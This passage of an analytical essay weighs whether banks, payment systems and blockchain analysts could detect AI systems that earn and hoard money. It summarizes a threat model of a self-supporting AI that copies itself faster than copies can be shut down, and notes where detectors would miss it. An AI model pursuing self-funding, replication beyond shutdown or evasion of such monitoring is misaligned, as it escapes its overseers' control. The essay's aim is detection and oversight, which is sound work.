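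Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded market situations with three recent models and found no sign that stronger models do better. The quality of the models' choices did not differ measurably. They caution that replaying past situations does not show what the models would earn in live trading, and the test covered only short-term trading. An AI could be much better at selling software or services than at trading.

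### Threat models that assume an income

Some researchers worry more about an AI that supports itself and no longer needs an owner than about one that an owner sets up openly. Qu and colleagues call the self-supporting kind a self-sovereign agent and describe four stages leading to it. In the first, a person pays for everything the AI uses. In the second, the AI earns enough to cover its own costs. In the third, it can copy itself to new computers faster than others can shut the copies down. In the fourth, it can also adapt its methods when conditions change.

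The AI reaches the second stage when its expected revenue is at least equal to its costs:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + computers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

The AI in the example easily meets this condition, since it earns $200 a day and spends $60. The evidence that a real AI could do so is weak. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's own report that his AI published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day, a seventh of the income in the example. They also cite one company's claim that its model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day. These figures would leave about $5 a day before other costs, but they describe different systems and neither has been independently confirmed.

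Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of AI systems supporting themselves for long periods. In a 2025 test on freelance projects, the best system completed only 2.5 percent to an acceptable standard. Later systems probably do better, and they are getting cheaper to run. Qu and colleagues also argue that one profitable niche would be enough for an AI to support itself. This seems right, but a niche that one AI can fill cheaply will soon attract others, which would push the income down.

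Their account also covers who ends up with the money, which affects the measures. A developer could let the AI keep all its earnings in its own wallet, or have it pay everything into a wallet the developer also controls. Or the AI could keep a reserve for its own costs and pass on part of anything above that, like a treasury sweep. If the AI in the example kept $420 and passed on the whole $140 surplus each day, its wallet would have a pass-through ratio of 1.0 once the reserve was full.

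In the consolidated view, the result depends on whether the AI and its developer count as one owner or two. If they are two, the $140 is a payment to someone else and the ratio stays at 1.0, but if they are one, the transfer drops out and the ratio is 0.30 again. The law does not recognize software as an independent legal actor, so a bank or court would probably treat the developer as the owner of both wallets, if it could find the developer.

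Investigators face the same problem with software that moves criminal money. MPost's *TRM Labs Report* (2026) summarizes a report by a firm that sells blockchain analysis. The firm holds that responsibility falls on the people who design, deploy, use or profit from an AI, and that investigators have to trace who controls it. The firm also claims that such systems can split and exchange funds within seconds, but MPost's summary gives no measurements of how long the money stayed anywhere, so it doesn't show how often they do this.

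## How many legitimate accounts would be flagged alongside it

An AI that earns money and spends it immediately can make its owner's bank account look like a money mule's. Even if a detector could spot such accounts as reliably as the best models spot mules, it could still flag many legitimate accounts, because AIs that accumulate money are presumably very rare. The three views of speed also differ on whether a signal that separates two groups on average is useful when one group is tiny.

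### One alert in 550

Suppose 100 of a country's 10 million accounts belong to accumulating AIs. The graph model that Ahmad and Deodhar tested in India found 90 percent of mule accounts and wrongly flagged 0.495 percent of other accounts. At the same rates, it would flag 90 of the AI accounts and about 49,500 others, so about one in 550 flagged accounts would belong to an AI.

The same result comes from multiplying odds:

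odds that an alert is right = odds before the alert × (share of targets found ÷ false-alarm rate)

Before an alert, the odds that an account is AI-run are 1 to 99,999. An alert multiplies those odds by 182 (0.90 divided by 0.00495), raising them to about 1 to 550. In the Indian test, where mules were far more common, the same multiplier raised the odds to about 5 to 1.

OCBC's analysts would need nine and a half years to review these alerts at 100 cases a week. For half the alerts to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 90 of the 10 million accounts, or 0.0009 percent.

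The Indian test was too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the model had flagged none of the 13,737 innocent accounts, its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 0.022 percent (the 95 percent confidence limit, calculated by dividing three by the number of accounts). Across 10 million accounts, that rate would produce almost 2,200 false alarms, and only one alert in 25 would be correct. A bank would have to test the detector on hundreds of thousands of accounts, and have someone check the results, before it could trust an alert about something so rare.

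Running the detector again a month later would help if the false alarms were random. Of the 90 AI-run accounts, 81 would get a second alert, and about 245 innocent accounts would get two by chance, so about one in four accounts flagged twice would be AI-run. But the water company empties its collection accounts every evening, so a detector that flags them in May will flag them again in June. If half of the false alarms came from fixed habits like this, about 24,800 innocent accounts would be flagged twice, and only about one in 300 accounts flagged twice would be AI-run.

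### Searching one kind of account at a time

The Indian model's false-alarm rate comes from retail accounts, where fast pass-through is probably rarest. Most people receive their pay once or twice a month, spend it over several weeks and keep some back, so money that leaves within an hour is unusual. By contrast, brokerage customers use their accounts to turn cash into investments, and an evening sweep removes any cash left over. A blockchain wallet costs little or nothing to open, so its owner can use it once and empty it, and can trade at any hour.

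For each kind of account, the table assumes a million accounts, ten of them run by AI, and a detector that finds nine of those ten. The wallet rate is the share of addresses that Climaco's pass-through rule flagged, and the brokerage rate is invented.

| Accounts searched | False-alarm rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Alerts for each AI-run account found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.495 percent | 4,950 | About 550 |
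| Blockchain wallets | 2.4 percent | 24,000 | About 2,700 |
| Brokerage | 5 percent | 50,000 | About 5,600 |

The order could change with better data. Climaco's addresses lay close to a sanctioned one, where fast transfers may be more common than elsewhere. Curtis classed a much smaller share of trading addresses as machines, but used criteria other than how long they held money. Many of the East African mobile-money users in Mattsson's data spent their deposits within minutes, so retail accounts are not slow everywhere.

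AI-run accounts are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If Qu and colleagues are right that self-supporting AI systems will rely on cryptocurrency, there might be 100 of them among the million wallets and only ten among the million retail accounts. The wallet search would find 90 of them and flag 24,000 others, or one correct alert in about 270, which is twice the rate of the retail search. The best place to look is therefore where AI-run accounts are most common relative to honest accounts that move money quickly, but nobody has counted AI-run accounts anywhere.

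### Payments that AI agents make for customers

Some of the legitimate accounts flagged will also use software to move money. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person or firm, have started to make payments on the instructions of a named customer. Card networks and blockchain companies want this business, but the volumes so far are small.

Reporting on Visa's annual results in late October, Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, wrote that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in the year, up 9 percent, and did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expects agent payments to remain "very small" relative to Visa's business through 2027. Visa has nearly 50 AI partners with live services and expects to double that number in the coming months. In July, Mastercard cited research that put agents'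 share of online purchases worldwide at 0.4 percent by number and 0.2 percent by value, so the average agent purchase would be half the size of the average online purchase. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Mastercard's agent payments are growing week by week but are not yet significant overall.

Payments made by shopping agents may add very few accounts that fill and empty quickly. When an agent pays with a customer's card, the customer's bank sees another card purchase, and the balance behaves as it did before. But suppose 1 percent of the 10 million account holders gave an agent a separate account and topped it up just before each purchase. That would create 100,000 accounts that fill and empty within minutes, and a detector that flagged them all would be correct in about one of every 1,660 flags.

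The nearest thing to this already in use is x402, a payment method that the crypto exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed. It lets a program pay for a single request to a website, as follows:

1. The program asks a server for something, such as a piece of data.
2. The server replies with a price, using an old web code (402) that means "payment required".
3. The program repeats the request and attaches a signed permission to take that amount from its wallet, almost always in USDC.
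4. A go-between called a facilitator checks the permission, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

### How much of the x402 traffic is real

Published counts of x402 payments differ widely, and most of them measure something other than AI agents at work.

| Source | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis, without identified test and artificial traffic | May 2025 to April 21, 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
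| Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | Over $73 million |
| TRM Labs | May 2025 to early September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis, Base blockchain only | To the end of September 2026 | 138.5 million | Not given |
| Bitquery, on five blockchains | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

The first row comes from Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, reports the Keyrock figures, and Ishtiaque's *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (2026) reports the Chainalysis figure. Keyrock's total is almost five times Visa's for nearly the same twelve months. Visa's article describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of about 14 cents.

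Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted every payment with the same technical form as x402, which totaled $2.6 billion. Almost nine-tenths of that went through one program on the Arbitrum blockchain that moves money between chains. About seven-tenths of the payments by number came from what Bitquery regards as agents on two other blockchains, but these added up to only about $57,000, averaging less than half a cent each. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment is identical on the blockchain to any other USDC transfer made with a signed permission, so Bitquery's count is only an upper limit on x402 payments.

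The number of payments is also easy to inflate. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the facilitator pays the fees, so an interested party can manufacture payments almost for free. Someone could add a million payments to the total by sending the same cent back and forth between two wallets.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for TRM Labs, is the most careful published attempt to find the agents. Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total from $52.7 million to $25.62 million. The looser of his two tests for agents accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer had either joined a public register of agents or paid more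 than one seller. Over 16 months, agents accounted for 7.5 percent of the remaining money (about $1.9 million) under the looser test and 0.6 percent (about $154,000) under the stricter one.

Hodge acknowledges that an agent that buys one service at a fixed price would look like an ordinary script, and neither test would flag it. The tests would also miss the accumulating AI that earns $200 a day, because it pays for computing in one $60 transfer and payments have to average less than a dollar to be flagged. A method that finds shopping agents may therefore not find an AI that is saving money.

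It is hard to establish how fast legitimate traffic is growing. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* cites Artemis data showing that the monthly value of x402 payments fell 77 percent, from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. The monthly number of payments peaked at 4.85 million in December. Twelve months at that peak would total only 58 million payments, about half of the 109.6 million in the Visa article, which also relies on Artemis. Hodge found that the number of agents rose in spring 2026, peaked in the middle of the year and then fell, while the agents moved only $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

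At these sizes, a bank's detector would rarely flag x402 users, because their payments are too small to meet a minimum amount like the $1,000 in the MonLAD example. Hodge sees a risk in this, since agents' payments fall below almost every limit on value and above almost every limit on number. A bank that lowered its minimum amount to catch AI systems while they were still small would also catch the wallets of ordinary customers' agents.

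### Project Hertha

One way to reduce false alarms is to look at more than one bank's data. *Project Hertha* (2025), by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested whether the operator of a national payment system, which handles payments between all the banks, could help each bank find criminal accounts.

No real data of this kind was available, so the researchers built an artificial version of Britain's retail payments. According to the full report, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, they trained a model on anonymized bank records and used it to generate a year of payments, with 308 million transactions among 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks. They then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, designed with experts' help. About 1 percent of the accounts were illicit.

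The imaginary banks could see all of their own customers' activity, across every payment method. The payment system could see only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code number for the sender and recipient. The researchers trained the models on the first nine months of the year, using seven of the ten types of scheme, and tested them on the last three months with all ten. In every comparison, the models flagged the same number of accounts, 1 percent of the total.

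| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schemes | 44 percent | 39 percent | 49 percent |
| The seven types used in training | 52 percent | 48 percent | 57 percent |
| The three new types | 33 percent | 31 percent | 41 percent |

The Hub's summary gives the gains as 12 percent overall and 26 percent for new types of scheme. These are relative increases, not percentage points. The banks found five more illicit accounts in every hundred, and eight more when the scheme was new. (The rounded figures in the table give increases of 11 and 24 percent, so the published ones presumably come from unrounded data.)

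If the same shares applied to 100 AI-run accounts among 10 million, flagging 1 percent of accounts would produce 100,000 alerts. The banks alone would find 44 of the AI-run accounts, and with the payment system's help they would find 49. That help would raise the share of correct alerts from about one in 2,270 to about one in 2,040.

The Hub reports a much larger effect from an earlier project, Aurora, in which institutions shared data and analyzed it together. Aurora produced 80 percent fewer false alarms than institutions working separately with fixed rules. The same cut would reduce the 49,500 false alarms in the first example to 9,900, or one correct alert in 111. However, part of Aurora's gain may come from using something better than fixed rules. The model in the first example already does that, so the cut might be smaller there.

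This kind of search would probably help less in finding an accumulating AI than the averages suggest. The payment system helped most with schemes that used many accounts at many banks, and much less with those that used few accounts and a mix of payment methods. An AI with one bank account and one brokerage account is closer to the second kind.

The researchers also tried models that look for unusual accounts without learning from past cases. These models found only 6 percent of the illicit accounts, and 92 to 95 percent of their alerts were wrong. A trained model found 39 percent of the illicit accounts. Nobody has a set of confirmed accumulating AIs to train on, so anyone starting a search today would have to use an untrained model or hope that one trained on mules would work. The Hub also left out business accounts, so the test contained no swept collection accounts or payroll companies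 for the models to flag by mistake.

### What a bank, a payment system and a public ledger can see

The consolidated view distinguished the mule from the AI that bought shares, so the wider view would help most if it could remove own-account transfers. That requires a record of both ends of the transfer and knowledge that both accounts have the same owner.

| Observer | Payments in view | Knowledge of owners | Own-account transfers it could remove |
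|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Everything its own customers send and receive | Names and documents for its own customers | Those between its own accounts, and others if the payee's details reveal them |
| Payment system | Payments between banks on that system | Code numbers only, in Hertha | None, unless it links codes to names |
| Public blockchain | Every transfer and balance on that chain | Addresses without names | Only those that analysts can infer from patterns |

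Suppose the AI's owner has an account at one bank and sends $140 a day to his broker, whose account is at another. His bank knows his name and can probably recognize the broker, but it cannot see whether the money stays there. The payment system records both accounts, but the receiving account belongs to the broker and takes in money from thousands of investors every day. If the owner used stablecoins instead, anyone could follow the $140 to the next wallet and see that it was still there a month later, but they could not tell whether the same person controlled both wallets.

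A payment system could use more information than it did in Hertha. The Hub notes that many payment systems hold names and addresses in practice, but using them properly would mean linking them to outside records. The researchers left this out because it raises privacy concerns. Even with names, a payment system would miss a transfer between two accounts at the same bank if the bank settled it on its own books.

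In an x402 payment, the facilitator submits the transaction to the blockchain, so the sending address belongs to the facilitator and not to the buyer. Ling and colleagues had to read the signed permission inside each transaction to find out which wallet had paid. They warn that nothing on the blockchain records who controls that wallet. Hodge adds that people can claim an agent's address as their own in public registers, but nobody verifies the claims and most users don't make one.

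### Ranking accounts for a second check

Supporters of using speed as a signal can reply that a bank does not have to accuse everyone on the list. It can rank the accounts and look more closely at the top ones. Ranking also avoids having to choose a cut-off. In the Indian study, RelGNN ranked accounts better than Ahmad and Deodhar's own model, with an average precision of 0.860 against 0.815, but caught 42 fewer mules at its fixed cut-off. That cut-off was so near the top of the scale that a small difference between the tuning and test accounts made it miss many mules.

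Hertha partly supports the reply. Of the 500 accounts that the payment system's model ranked highest, only 5 percent were innocent. That is about 25 mistakes among some 250,000 accounts, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. The 475 correct alerts were roughly a tenth of all the illicit accounts, judging by the results for the Hub's longest list. At the same rates, a search for 100 AI-run accounts among 10 million would find about nine, miss the other 91 and flag about 1,000 accounts that are not AI-run. About one alert in 110 would be right, and OCBC's analysts could read the whole list in ten weeks. The estimate also depends on AI-run accounts ranking as high as launderers do, whereas a ranking by speed alone would put trading bots first.

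The second check has to be cheap or the list has to be short. At an hour each, the 49,590 alerts in the first example would keep about 28 people busy for a year. If the check then cleared 99 percent of the innocent accounts and wrongly cleared a tenth of the AI-run ones, 81 AI-run accounts and 495 others would remain, so one in seven would be right. To get that far, it would need to answer questions that payment times and amounts cannot:

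- Does the money go to other accounts of the same owner, to suppliers or to strangers?
- Does a person choose the payments, or does software, and who can change its instructions or stop it?
- Did a named customer authorize the software to spend, and up to what limit?
- How much has it kept, where is the money, and who can withdraw it?

Card networks are starting to record answers to the third question. Mastercard's Agent Pay verifies that the buyer authorized the agent and informs the shop and the card-issuing bank that an agent is paying. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent stores what the buyer wanted as part of the payment. Visa (2026) announced a directory of agents and merchants that it has verified as legitimate. A bank could use records like these to clear customers' shopping agents without an analyst's review.

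They would help less with the AI that sells a service and reinvests the proceeds, because Agent Pay and the directory cover purchases, not the AI's bank transfers to a broker. A missing record would also mean little while most agents are unregistered. The analyst would have to ask the owner, who could answer the second and fourth questions honestly in a few minutes or falsely claim that he approves every payment himself. The bank could test that claim by asking him to explain a few recent payments, but software that keeps good notes could write the explanations for him.
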